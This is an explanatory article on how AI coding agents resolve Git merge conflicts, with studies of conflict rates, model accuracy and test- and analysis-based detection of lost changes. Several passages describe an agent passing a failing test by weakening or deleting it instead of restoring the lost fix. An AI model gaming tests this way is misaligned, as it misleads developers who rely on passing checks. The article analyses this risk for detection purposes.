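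The file contained no conflict markers, and the software reported no error when writing it. Blank lines are valid in Markdown, so the ordinary Markdown and link checks passed, and the damaged pull request entered the merge queue. While it was queued, an independent review found the loss by comparing the merge commit with its parent. A later commit restored the text.

The commits before and after the merge are public, so other people can verify what disappeared, which they can't do with the Cursor report about missing history. But the commits don't show why it disappeared. The user suggested that Antigravity had either chosen empty replacements or made a faulty edit when writing the file. In the second case, the model might have produced a good resolution that never reached the file, and a better model wouldn't have prevented the loss. The surviving records don't identify the model, and a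 single user report can't show how often this happens.

### Edited tests and stored resolutions

An agent can make a failing test pass by changing either the code or the test. Schesch and Ernst cite GenProg, an earlier program that repaired bugs by evolving changes to the code. Its repairs usually passed the tests by deleting functionality, deleting tests or fitting the tests' specific inputs. They judge a model's resolution by comparing it with the developers' version instead of running the project's tests, partly because they are concerned about such shortcuts.

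An agent resolving a conflict has the same opportunity as GenProg, though GenProg repaired programs rather than merging branches. When GitHub announced that Copilot can resolve conflicts, it also gave "Fix the failing tests" as an example instruction. Suppose a merge has dropped the cap from `retry_delay`, and the main side's test fails. An agent could follow the instruction by restoring the cap or by raising the test's limit from 60 seconds to 1,025. Either change makes the test pass, but the second allows the 17-minute wait that the cap was meant to prevent. Editing a test can also be right, for example if 60 was only chosen as a round number.

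Git can repeat a bad resolution. An optional feature called rerere, short for "reuse recorded resolution", stores how someone resolved a conflict and applies the same text if the conflict returns. This saves work when a developer repeatedly merges or rebases a long-lived branch. But if a model resolves `retry_delay` by keeping the branch's line and the developer commits the result, rerere stores that mistake. When the developer later notices the missing cap, resets the branch and tries the merge again, rerere puts the same wrong line back. By default, Git still lists the file as unresolved, but an agent that only looks for conflict markers will find none and may stage the file without checking it. The developer can prevent another replay by running `git rerere forget` on the file while the conflict is in progress.

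A correct resolution can also produce a wrong merge when rerere reuses it, because Git identifies the conflict from the text of the two sides and ignores the base. Suppose the base of one merge had no cap, and Git stored a resolution that keeps both the cap and the jitter. If the same two lines conflict again in a file where the branch side had deliberately removed an older cap, Git can apply the stored resolution and put a cap back. Git normally keeps these records in a single copy of the repository, so other developers don't receive them. But agents working in separate worktrees, which are linked working directories of one repository, share these records, so one agent's wrong resolution can reappear in another's merge.

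## How often conflicts occur and how often models resolve them wrongly

The number of changes a project loses in merges depends on how often its branches conflict and how often the resolutions are wrong. Researchers have measured both rates for coding agents and language models, but mostly in separate studies of different code.

### How often agents' pull requests conflict

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge 142,652 pull requests by five coding agents into their target branches. The requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and all were either still open or closed without a merge. For open requests, they used the current version of the target branch, and for closed ones, they reconstructed the branch as it stood when the request closed. Deleted repositories and missing commits ruled out about a quarter of the requests. Git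 reported a conflict in 29,609 of the remaining 107,026, or 27.67 percent.

Half of the conflicting requests had conflicts in no more than two files, but some had much larger conflicts. On average, a conflicting request had 11 conflict regions and 540 conflicting lines.

The rate varied by agent, from 15.24 percent for GitHub Copilot to 31.85 percent for OpenAI Codex, with Cursor, Devin and Claude Code in between. Codex wrote 69 percent of the requests, so the overall rate is close to Codex's. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the requests, the projects they came from or how long they stayed open, so the differences may reflect how people use each agent more than how well it works.

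Among small requests, the conflict rate rose clearly with size. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. In a group with a median of 2 changed lines, about 9.9 percent conflicted. The rate was almost 30 percent at a median of 25 lines and 32 to 33 percent between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for the largest requests. Splitting up a request might not reduce the total number of conflicts. At these rates, twelve 2-line requests would produce about 1.2 conflicts in total, compared with 0.3 for one 25-line request, although each conflict would probably be easier to resolve.

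The 27.67 percent figure probably overstates how often agents' pull requests conflict in general, because it covers only unmerged requests. Some of these may have remained unmerged because of a conflict, and an open request falls further behind main over time. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged requests because they could not reliably reconstruct conflicts that people had resolved during review. Those conflicts are the most relevant to silent reversals, since a wrong resolution does lasting harm only if someone merges it.

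Xu and colleagues tested whether pull requests written by AI agents conflict with each other. They took one pair of simultaneously open requests from each of 747 projects, so that a few busy projects couldn't dominate the result, and Git could replay 716 of the merges. The requests conflicted in 19.8 percent of pairs written by the same agent (119 of 601) and 41.7 percent of pairs written by two different agents (48 of 115).

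The same researchers no longer claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared same-agent and mixed pairs within the same 60 projects. They found conflicts in 17 same-agent pairs and 26 mixed pairs, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.078). Mixed pairs also make up only 0.5 percent of simultaneously open pairs, so 19.8 percent is the more useful figure for most projects.

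The two studies measure different events. Suppose an open pull request adds jitter to `retry_delay`. If the cap is already in main, the request conflicts with its target branch, which is the kind of conflict Ogenrwot and Businge counted. If the cap is in another open request, both may merge cleanly with the current main, and only testing them together reveals the conflict. Once someone merges either request, the other conflicts with main. The populations also differ, because the earlier dataset includes only unmerged agent pull requests, although Xu and colleagues describe it as covering all of them.

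A low conflict rate per pair can still mean many conflicts, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of open requests. Ten open requests form 45 pairs, and at a conflict rate of 19.8 percent, about nine of those pairs would conflict.

Some conflicts between two pull requests involve older changes on main. Subramanian and colleagues found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two requests had not edited any of the same files. This can happen when the branches started from different versions of main. Git compares both branches with their last common version, so it treats every change made to main between the two starting points as part of the newer branch. When the researchers tried to reapply each request's own edits to the common version, they succeeded for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Someone resolving such a conflict may think they are choosing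 between two new proposals when one side is a fix that a colleague merged into main weeks earlier.

### How often models match the developers

Schesch and Ernst built Merge-Bench from conflicts that developers had already resolved. They searched up to 1,000 branches in each candidate project for merges, repeated each merge in Git to recreate the conflict, and used the text the developers had committed as the correct answer. This produced 7,938 hunks from 1,439 projects in 11 programming languages without anyone labelling them by hand.

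The filters favoured easier conflicts. Schesch and Ernst dropped any hunk in which either side, the base or the resolution was longer than 20 lines. They also dropped resolutions longer than the two sides and the base combined, since these probably contained new code. They acknowledge that the size limit may exclude some of the hardest merges and make the models look better than they are. The developers' resolutions were also almost certainly in the commercial models' training data, though the text of the conflicts does not appear in the repositories.

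A model's answer counts as a match if it contains the same code as the developers' version once comments and differences in spacing have gone. Any other code counts as different, and an answer that returns the conflict unchanged counts as unresolved. These are the results for Java from the four commercial models that matched most often, and from Schesch and Ernst's own LLMergeJ:

| Model | Same code as developers | Different code | Conflict left in place |
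|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% |

Across all 11 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the developers' resolutions for 52.6 percent of hunks and wrote different code for 42.1 percent. Java was one of the easier languages. C was among the hardest, and the models left many C conflicts unresolved.

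A tool can reach a match rate of around 50 percent without much understanding of the code. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* cites a study of Java projects in which 87 percent of developers' resolutions consisted entirely of lines from the two sides. Subramanian and colleagues tested simple rules on 1,469 hunks from conflicts between agents' pull requests. Always keeping the later pull request's side and discarding the other gave exactly the text that the project ended up with in 49.6 percent of hunks. Always keeping the earlier side did so in 28.4 percent, and joining the two sides in 12.8 percent. None of these rules reproduced the final text in the remaining 23.8 percent. The researchers haven't yet run a language model on these hunks, so the figures can't be compared directly with Merge-Bench.

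### The cost of guessing

Match rates don't show whether a model saves developers any work, because a wrong resolution can be worse than none. Schesch and Ernst make this point and suggest weighing the two outcomes. Let a correct resolution be worth 1 and an unresolved conflict 0, and let a wrong resolution cost *k*. The average value of using a model is then:

```
value = share correct − k × share wrong
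```

If every answer with different code is wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's value on Java is 62.5 − 34.1*k* points per 100 conflicts, where *k* is the number of points lost for each wrong resolution. The developers would be better off without the model if *k* is more than about 1.8.

Schesch and Ernst write that all of their models do more harm than good if a wrong resolution is twice as bad as a correct one is good (*k* = 2). Their results across all 11 languages support this, but Grok 4 is an exception on Java alone. It resolved 39.7 percent of Java hunks correctly and 17.9 percent wrongly, so its net value is 39.7 − (2 × 17.9), or 3.9 points. Every other model in the Java comparison has a negative value, and Grok 4's value across all 11 languages is −10.1 points.

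| Model | Java value at k = 1 | Java value at k = 2 | Break-even k, Java | Break-even k, all 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.4 | −5.7 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| LLMergeJ | 23.4 | −12.1 | 1.66 | Java only |
| o3 Pro | 19.2 | −15.9 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.6 | −4.0 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Grok 4 | 21.8 | 3.9 | 2.22 | 1.52 |

Grok 4 does well here because it left 42.4 percent of the Java conflicts unresolved. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved more of them correctly but made nearly twice as many errors. Grok 4 is the better choice once *k* exceeds about 1.4. Schesch and Ernst note that developers can make a model more cautious by changing its prompt or, if they train the model themselves, by changing the reward for leaving a conflict in place.

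By the same reasoning, guessing how to resolve a single conflict is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 67 percent for *k* = 2 and 91 percent for *k* = 10.

Realistic values of *k* vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 100 popular GitHub projects in which three-quarters of conflicting merges took up to 1.77 hours to resolve. Suppose a correct resolution saves a developer one hour. A wrong one that fails to compile might waste only a few minutes, so *k* would be well below 1. A lost fix that goes unnoticed until customers complain could take a full working day to find and restore, so *k* would be about 8 before counting any harm to the customers. The average depends heavily on rare errors with a high *k*. If nine wrong resolutions in ten have a *k* of 0 because the build catches them, and the tenth has a *k* of 20, the average is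 2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's value is already negative.

The calculation also depends on how many of the differing answers are wrong. If a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's differing answers were acceptable alternatives, its break-even point on Java would rise from 1.8 to about 2.8.

### Newer models and older merge tools

The models in Merge-Bench date from 2025. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* evaluated ConflictAgent with two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The conflicts came from ConflictBench, a set of 180 conflicts from 180 Java projects. People had labelled each conflict as true, meaning the two changes were incompatible and required judgement, or false, meaning the edits overlapped but a good tool could have combined them.

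The evaluation gave each model 93 conflicts and excluded those where the developers' resolution was missing or hard to locate in the merged file, leaving 49 true conflicts and 18 false ones. On the true conflicts, GPT-5.4 matched the developers' resolution in 27 of 49 cases (55.1 percent) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29 of 47 (61.7 percent), excluding its two empty answers. The sample is too small to establish which model is better, since the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from roughly 41 to 68 percent.

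These results don't show whether models have improved since Merge-Bench, because the tests differed. ConflictAgent's main prompt required an answer, while Merge-Bench allowed models to leave a conflict in place. People considered all 49 conflicts hard to combine. ConflictAgent also defined a match more loosely, with a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging whether each resolution meant the same as the developers', even if the code was different.

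The study checked this judge before relying on it. Five older merge tools had already attempted the ConflictBench conflicts, and people had labelled their output as desirable or not. The judge graded 292 of these attempts:

| Label given by people | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 117 | 64 |
| Not desirable | 0 | 111 |

Every resolution the judge accepted was good (100 percent precision), but it accepted only 117 of the 181 good resolutions (64.6 percent recall). The study therefore presents its match rates as lower bounds. If the judge missed the models' good resolutions at the same rate, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 85 percent.

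That estimate assumes the judge treats language models' output the same way as older tools' output, which may not be true. A model can write a convincing resolution that is wrong, while older tools mostly rearrange existing code. The judge also accepted four of the five model resolutions that failed ConflictAgent's structural checks, so its precision on models' output is below 100 percent. The true rate is probably higher than 55 percent, but the calibration doesn't guarantee it.

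The study also compared the models with the five older tools on the same 49 true conflicts. AutoMerge, the best of the five overall, matched the developers' resolutions in 18 cases (36.7 percent). The models scored 18 to 22 points higher, almost entirely because they produced gradable resolutions for more of the conflicts, as the study emphasises. Another tool, JDime, produced a gradable resolution for only 31 conflicts, but 17 of those (54.8 percent) matched, which is almost the same rate as GPT-5.4's.

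Counting every unresolved conflict as a failure makes sense for measuring how much work a tool takes on, but it treats leaving a conflict alone as no better than resolving it wrongly. GPT-5.4 gets 27 conflicts right and 22 wrong, while JDime gets 17 right and 14 wrong. Under the cost formula, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead at *k* = 1, but JDime does better once *k* exceeds 1.25. If Gemini 3.5 Flash's two empty answers count as wrong, it stays ahead of JDime until *k* reaches 2. These crossover points are rough because the strict judge probably counted some good resolutions as wrong for all three.

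AI companies have released stronger models since this evaluation, and those models may resolve fewer conflicts wrongly. A team using one would still need to know how much damage the remaining errors do.

### Build conflicts and whole merges

Merge-Bench and ConflictAgent test only textual conflicts. In *How Effectively Do Large Language Models Help with Build Conflict Resolution?*, Towqir, Zang and colleagues tested language models on 83 build conflicts from 55 real Java merges. Three of the researchers compared each answer with the developers' repair and counted it as correct if it had the same effect.

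The number of conflicts OpenAI's o4-mini resolved depended heavily on the information in the prompt. It resolved 40 when given only the few edits that broke the build, 24 when given the full set of changes on both sides, and 51 when given both. The full set alone made it hard for the model to find the problem, and seven of the merges were too large for it to process.

With the combined prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved the most conflicts, 59 of the 83. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 54 and Llama 4 Maverick resolved 21. Models may do worse in everyday use, because the researchers had already isolated the edits responsible for each failure.

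A conflict from fastjson, a Java library, shows why seeing the wider changes helps. One side removed an import and replaced the calls that depended on it with calls to the project's own method. The other side added a new call that needed the import. Restoring the import makes the project compile but brings back a dependency that a developer had just removed. The full changes show how that developer replaced the other calls, so a model can replace the new call in the same way.

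In a conflict from Jedis, another Java library, o4-mini did undo a removal. One side had deleted the field `timeout`, and the other had added a method that used it. The developers resolved the conflict by removing the field from the new method. In this test, the prompt also listed common repair rules, including one to restore a deleted import if new code needed it. The model applied this rule to the field and put `timeout` back. The build had failed only because the field was missing, so a successful build would have hidden the reversal.

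Of the 17 conflicts that o4-mini failed to resolve with any prompt, 12 needed an unusual repair specific to the project. In some of these, one side renamed something and the other added code that used the old name. The developers deleted the new code, while the model updated it to use the new name. Neither side's edits showed why the developers no longer wanted that code.

A merge usually has to be right as a whole, which is harder than resolving one hunk. On *GitGoodBench*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reproduced the developers' merge in 8 of 60 cases. It did so for 7 of the 31 merges with a single conflict, 1 of the 13 with several conflicts in one file, and none of the 16 with conflicts in several files. Fourteen of the 60 attempts ended in an error, such as a patch that Git could not apply.

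GPT-4o is now an old model, but errors on individual hunks add up for newer models too. If a model got each hunk right 62.5 percent of the time, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Java, and its errors were independent, it would resolve a five-hunk merge entirely correctly less than 10 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, a model that got each hunk right 95 percent of the time would correctly resolve all 11 hunks of an average conflicting agent pull request only 57 percent of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that misunderstands a change may make the same mistake in every hunk, and one that understands it may get them all right.

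Merging is harder when agents must also decide which pull requests to merge and in what order. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) gives agents this task with a queue of interacting pull requests. Models completed the queue exactly in only 8 of 324 runs.

### Silent reversals within the error rates

None of these evaluations counts silent reversals separately. Suppose the developers had resolved the `retry_delay` conflict with `min(2**n, 60) + random()`. A model might instead cap the total, which would be defensible, keep only the branch's line, which would lose the cap, or misspell `random`, which would cause an error as soon as the function ran. Merge-Bench would classify all three answers as different code, so silent reversals could make up almost none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.1 percent or a large part of it.

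The matches may also contain reversals, because Schesch and Ernst assume that the developers were right, though they acknowledge this may be false. If the developers had lost the cap by mistake, a model that made the same mistake would receive full credit, and one that kept the cap would not.

Looser scoring can hide lost changes. ConGra, a benchmark of 44,948 conflicts, accepts a resolution if any one of its similarity scores exceeds 80 percent, according to Schesch and Ernst. A resolution that drops a one-line fix could therefore pass.

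To count reversals, researchers would have to identify what each side changed in every conflict and check whether the effect of each change survived in the model's resolution. They would also need to know whether the developers meant to drop any change whose effect was lost.

### Conflicts and defects in developers' own merges

Developers also make mistakes when they resolve conflicts by hand, but there is no comparable error rate for them. Brindescu and colleagues (2020) studied merges in 143 open-source projects and, according to Towqir and colleagues, found that nearly 20 percent had conflicts and that 75 percent of those conflicts required developers to reason about the program's logic. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a similar conflict rate from a study of 2,731 Java projects. Both rates are lower than the 27.67 percent for agents' pull requests, but this doesn't establish that agents cause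 more conflicts than people do, because the lower rates come from merges that people completed, while the agents' pull requests were all unmerged.

Schesch and Ernst cite the same study by Brindescu and colleagues for the claim that merge conflicts often cause software defects. A link between conflicts and later defects can't show how often developers choose the wrong resolution, because code that several people are changing at once may be more prone to faults even when they merge it carefully. The SafeMerge check of merges that developers had probably resolved by hand comes closer to measuring this, but it covered only 14 merges and didn't establish which violations were bugs.

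In a fair comparison, developers and models would resolve the same unfamiliar hunks with the same information, and other people would judge the results. Merge-Bench can't provide this comparison because it defines the developers' resolution as correct.

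## Detecting lost changes with tests and program analysis

The merged project's tests may not reveal a lost fix, because the merge also determines which tests survive. If a model keeps the branch's line in `retry_delay` and deletes the main side's failing test, every remaining test passes. Tests can also be lost by accident. If both sides edited the same test file and the model keeps the branch's whole version, the merge loses every test added to that file on main.

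### Running both sides' tests

The deleted test still exists in the main side's last commit. A CI job can run the merged code against the main side's test files, and then against the branch side's. In this merge, the main side's test fails because `retry_delay(10)` returns at least 1,024 instead of at most 60. If CI takes both sets of tests from the commits made before the merge, a model can't weaken them while resolving the conflict.

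Some failures will be legitimate. Suppose the base had a test that `retry_delay(3)` equals exactly 8. The developer who added jitter changed this test to accept anything from 8 to 9, but the main-side developer had no reason to touch it. Main's tests therefore still include the exact version, which almost always fails on a merge that keeps the jitter. If the branch had instead deleted `retry_delay` and switched to a library, all of main's tests for the function would stop with an error, and someone would have to check whether the library's waits were short enough.

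CI can separate many of these cases by running the failing test on the older versions too. The exact test passes on the base and the main side but fails on the branch side, so the branch had already changed that behaviour before the merge. The test for the cap fails on the base and passes on the main side, so it checks something the main-side developer introduced. If it fails on the merged code, the merge hasn't fully preserved that change.

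### The differential criterion

This comparison gives a rule that a program can apply. If a test fails on the base, passes on one side and fails on the merge, the merge has lost or disturbed that side's change. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) treats such a test as a partial specification, meaning that it describes what the change was supposed to do only for the inputs the test uses.

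In the `retry_delay` example, the main side already has a test for the cap. The branch side has no test for the jitter, but a simple one could call the function twice and check that the two waits differ. The results would be as follows, ignoring the tiny chance that two random numbers are equal or that one is exactly zero:

| Version | `retry_delay(10)` is at most 60 | Two calls to `retry_delay(10)` differ | Two calls to `retry_delay(3)` differ |
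|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Main side | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Branch side | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Merge that keeps the branch's line | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Merge that keeps the main side's line | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Merge that caps the total | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Merge that adds jitter after the cap | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The cap test fails on the merge that keeps the branch's line, and the jitter tests fail on the merge that keeps the main side's line. The criterion therefore detects a reversal of either change.

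It also flags both defensible resolutions. After ten failures, no resolution can satisfy the formal condition for a conflict-free merge, so each of the four merges fails one of the first two tests. If the cap test accepted anything below 61 seconds, the merge that adds jitter after the cap would pass, and the one that keeps the branch's line would still be flagged. But whoever loosens the test needs to know that 60 seconds isn't a strict limit.

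A test's input also affects whether it detects a lost change. Capping the total cancels the jitter from the sixth failure onward, but the test in the last column uses only three failures, so it misses this.

*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) defines the same kind of loss by comparing values, much as the formal condition does. A change is lost when one side changes a variable's value and the merged program doesn't produce the new value. A reliable test that meets the differential criterion is evidence of such a loss.

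Some losses don't meet the criterion. Da Silva and colleagues give an example based on jsoup, a Java library. A function for cleaning up text removed extra spaces twice, once directly and once through another function. Two developers noticed the duplication, and each deleted a different call. Git merged both deletions without a conflict, and the merged function no longer removed extra spaces. A test for extra spaces passes on the base and both sides, so it doesn't meet the criterion, which requires it to fail on the base. Detecting this kind of loss requires a second criterion, that a test passes on the base and both sides but fails on the merge.

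### Generating the missing tests

Developers often haven't written a test for the change that a merge loses. Da Silva and colleagues built SAM (SemAntic Merge), a tool that generates tests for Java programs. After Git completes a merge without a textual conflict, SAM looks for methods, constructors and fields that both sides changed. If it finds any, it builds the base, both sides and the merge, and runs test generators for each side. These include Randoop, which combines randomly chosen method calls, and Differential EvoSuite, which searches for tests that pass on one side and fail on the base, the first half of the criterion.

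The researchers tested SAM on 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges in 31 Java projects. In each pair, both sides had changed the same method, constructor or field. Six researchers judged by hand which pairs interfered with each other, and they wrote a test to demonstrate each case of interference. The generators had five minutes each per side. SAM produced these results:

| Researchers' judgement | SAM reported a conflict | SAM reported none |
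|---|---|---|
| Interference | 9 | 19 |
| No interference | 3 | 54 |

Three-quarters of SAM's warnings were correct, but it missed about two-thirds of the conflicts. All nine conflicts it found met the differential criterion. The rule for tests that fail only on the merge found none, perhaps because SAM generated tests from the two sides but not from the base.

One of the nine came from HikariCP, a library that manages database connections. One developer made the program count a new connection only if the variable `retries` was zero, while another changed the variable's starting value from zero to a number from the settings. Two unchanged lines separated the edits, so Git merged them cleanly. A generated test checked for 10 connections, the total in the version with the new starting value. The base version gave 12, and the merged program gave −30.

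The researchers could detect 13 of the 19 missed conflicts by adjusting the generated tests by hand. In Spring Boot, a Java framework, the two sides wrote different messages to the same log, but the generated test only checked that the logging object existed. In other cases, the test passed an empty value that stopped the method before it reached the changed code, or the changed code ran only with a working database session.

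SAM also discards tests that don't compile on the version being tested. If one side adds a new method, a test that calls it can't compile on the base, so it never counts as failing there. A merge that lost the whole method could go undetected if nothing else in the project called it. Counting such a test as a failure would let SAM detect the loss, but Da Silva and colleagues ignore errors because they expect them to cause false alarms.

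SAM doesn't run if Git reports a textual conflict, since the person resolving it may add new code. The differential criterion needs only the four versions, so a team could also apply it to a model's resolution, but SAM's results don't show how well this would work. Three of the 57 pairs without interference did come from merges with textual or build conflicts, where the people resolving them had discarded significant parts of the changes. Da Silva and colleagues counted SAM as correct for reporting no interference in these pairs. A tool that looks for silent reversals would have to flag the discarded parts, at least until someone confirmed that the developers meant to drop them.

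An earlier tool, TOM, also generated tests for merges. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (2020) reports that TOM found conflicts in 45 three-way merges and 87 octopus merges, which combine more than two branches at once.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can also write the tests. In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* ("Detecting Semantic Conflicts with LLM-Generated Tests"), Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) added the open model Code Llama 70B to SMAT, a tool that works like SAM. They used 79 cases from the earlier dataset, 29 of which they counted as conflicts. Every prompt included the method that both sides had changed, and some also included the surrounding class's fields and constructors or a summary of each side's changes.

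Across eight configurations, the model's tests found five of the 29 conflicts and caused no false alarms. Generating the tests took more than 132 hours in total on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors. The best single configuration found three conflicts in about 23 hours, while Differential EvoSuite found six in about two hours.

Only 5 to 12 percent of the tests compiled, depending on the configuration. In a separate comparison on two simpler projects, the compilation rate was roughly three to eight times as high, which suggests that Code Llama 70B struggled with the complexity of real code. The model is old, and its low rate probably doesn't apply to current coding agents, which can compile a test, read the error and try again. However, a test that compiles must still use an input that exposes the difference.

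The criterion filters out some bad tests, whoever writes them. A test that checks nothing passes on every version, so it can't trigger a warning. If a model misunderstands one side's change and writes a test that fails on that side, the test can't meet the criterion for that change. A model therefore only has to propose tests, not judge the merge itself, because running the tests on the four versions determines which ones count.

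One of the model's discoveries shows why a person still has to interpret a warning. All eight configurations detected a conflict in cloud-slang that SMAT's other generators had missed. The two sides had added different items to the same list, which had 23 items on one side and 21 on the other, and the model wrote a test that passes only if the list has exactly 23. A merged list with both sets of additions would be longer than either side's, so it would fail the test. Barbosa and colleagues count this as a semantic conflict, which it is by the value-based definition. But if the program doesn't depend on the list's length, a merge that keeps every item has lost nothing, and the test is too strict.

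### Checks that don't run the program

Other methods analyse the code without running it. They differ from tests in what they can detect and what they cost:

| Method | What it detects | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and structure check | Malformed code, leftover conflict markers and duplicate declarations | Very low | Any loss that leaves well-formed code |
| Both sides' existing tests | Lost behaviour that a developer had tested | Two test runs, plus runs on older versions to interpret failures | Behaviour that nobody tested |
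| Generated tests | Differences on the inputs that the generator tries | Minutes to hours, plus builds of all four versions | Behaviour that requires unusual inputs or outside services |
| Static analysis | Lines from one side that can affect lines from the other | Often seconds | Deleted lines and code outside the analysed part |
| Formal verification | Violations of a formal condition across all covered inputs | High | Language features that the verifier doesn't support |

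A syntax check is the easiest check to run, but it can't detect a silent reversal on its own. It is useful alongside a language model that reviews resolutions, because the model may accept invalid code. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* graded 132 resolutions, and five failed its deterministic structural check. Three didn't parse as Java, and two contained duplicate declarations. The language-model judge accepted four of the five.

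Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of invalid resolutions that the judge would accept runs from about 28 to 99 percent. Unlike the structural check, the judge compared each resolution's meaning with the developers' version. It was not given the complete merged file, so it may have been unable to detect that a declaration already appeared elsewhere. The result still shows that a language model's approval cannot replace running a parser, which takes very little computation.

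Static analysis checks how one part of a program can affect another. In *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis*, Santos de Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba (2023) labelled the lines in merged Java code by which side had added or modified them. Their tool reports possible interference when, for example, a value computed on one side's line reaches a line from the other side, or one side's assignment overwrites the other's.

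On 99 cases, the static analysis tool found 20 of 33 instances of interference and raised 26 false alarms. Running all of its analyses took a median of 17.8 seconds. In the 75 cases that allowed a direct comparison with generated tests, the tool found 60 percent of the conflicts and the tests found 14 percent, but only 45 percent of the tool's warnings were correct, compared with 80 percent of the tests' warnings.

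This kind of analysis has a higher detection rate but is poorly suited to finding silent reversals, because it examines only the merged version and can't detect a line that is missing from it. If a merge keeps only the branch's line in `retry_delay`, the merged function contains nothing from the main side's change to compare with the jitter. Santos de Jesus and colleagues identify deleted lines as a significant cause of missed conflicts, although in their cases developers had deleted the lines before the merge.

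The analysis is better suited to finding interference between two changes that both survive the merge. In the example of the loop that never ends, the capped delay flows into the loop's condition, and the analysis could report that connection if it covered both files. But the evaluation included only cases where both sides had changed the same method, so it doesn't measure how well the tool would detect this interference.

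Refactorings, which change the code's structure but preserve its behaviour, caused 14 of the 26 false alarms. For example, if one developer moves a calculation into a separate function without changing its result, the analysis still treats the moved lines as a change that might affect the other side's work. Lira and colleagues built RefFilter, which discards a warning if all the relevant edits on at least one side are refactorings.

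Lira and colleagues count 28 conflicts in the 99-case benchmark from earlier static-analysis research. On this benchmark, RefFilter reduced false alarms from 32 to 22, but it also reduced the number of conflicts found from 15 to 14. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of conflicts found, was 0.44. This wasn't significantly better than deciding by coin toss (p = 0.098), although RefFilter also shows developers which lines to inspect.

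In a second test on 1,087 merges, static analysis flagged 425. RefFilter discarded 91 of these warnings, and a manual check confirmed that 68 were harmless refactorings. Most of the mistaken discards involved a change to a variable's type, which the refactoring detectors had treated as harmless even when the new type could behave differently. After filtering, 334 merges (about 31 percent) still had warnings, and no one checked how many of those warnings were correct.

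A formal verifier such as SafeMerge tries to prove that a merge satisfies the formal condition for every input. Within the tool's assumptions, a successful proof would cover even inputs that no developer or test generator had tested. For `retry_delay`, though, a verifier would reject every possible resolution, and a developer would still have to decide which violation to accept.

The available comparisons also make it hard to say how reliable SafeMerge's warnings are. Santos de Jesus and colleagues report that 85 percent of the warnings were correct on SafeMerge's own full dataset, but only 22 percent were correct on the 30 cases that the two studies shared. Those 30 cases contained only five conflicts, so a few cases could change the 22 percent figure substantially. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* reports that SafeMerge failed to work on that paper's benchmark.

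### False alarms in everyday use

In the studies of SAM and static analysis, about a third of the sampled cases had conflicts. Such conflicts may be much rarer in everyday development. *Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) cites earlier research that found evidence of them in 3 to 28 percent of merges.

Rarer conflicts mean more false alarms for each real one. If both tools kept the detection and false-alarm rates from their main evaluations, 1,000 merges would produce roughly these numbers:

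| Merges with a conflict | Conflicts SAM finds | SAM's false alarms | Conflicts static analysis finds | Static analysis's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (3%) | 10 | 51 | 18 | 382 |
| 280 (28%) | 90 | 38 | 170 | 284 |

If 3 percent of merges had a conflict, developers would have to look at about five false alarms for each conflict that SAM found and 21 for each that static analysis found. These numbers are rough because SAM's false-alarm rate is based on only three cases. The true totals would probably be lower, since neither tool would normally examine a merge in which the two sides changed different methods.

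SAM's warnings are also easier to check than static ones. Each includes a test that a developer can run to see the difference and to confirm that a correction works. A static warning may identify the relevant lines, but the developer still has to work out whether they cause a problem.

Running both sides' existing tests is a sensible first step for merges resolved by a language model because it requires no new tools. Generated tests can then cover some of the changes that developers didn't test. Static analysis might be worth adding in code where an undetected conflict would cause serious harm, but blocking every merge it flags would stop a large share of a team's work.

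### When passing tests are misleading

A test can detect a loss only if it runs the affected code and checks the result. Among the merges with conflicts that Da Silva and colleagues studied, only nine came from projects whose tests ran the method in question. For those nine, the researchers recorded the data that the project's tests passed to the method so that generated tests could reuse it, but the data wasn't varied enough to trigger the conflicts. Coverage, the share of code that a project's tests run, can therefore be high while important behaviour goes unchecked. For example, a test that calls `retry_delay(3)` runs the function's only line but doesn't reveal whether the cap is still there.

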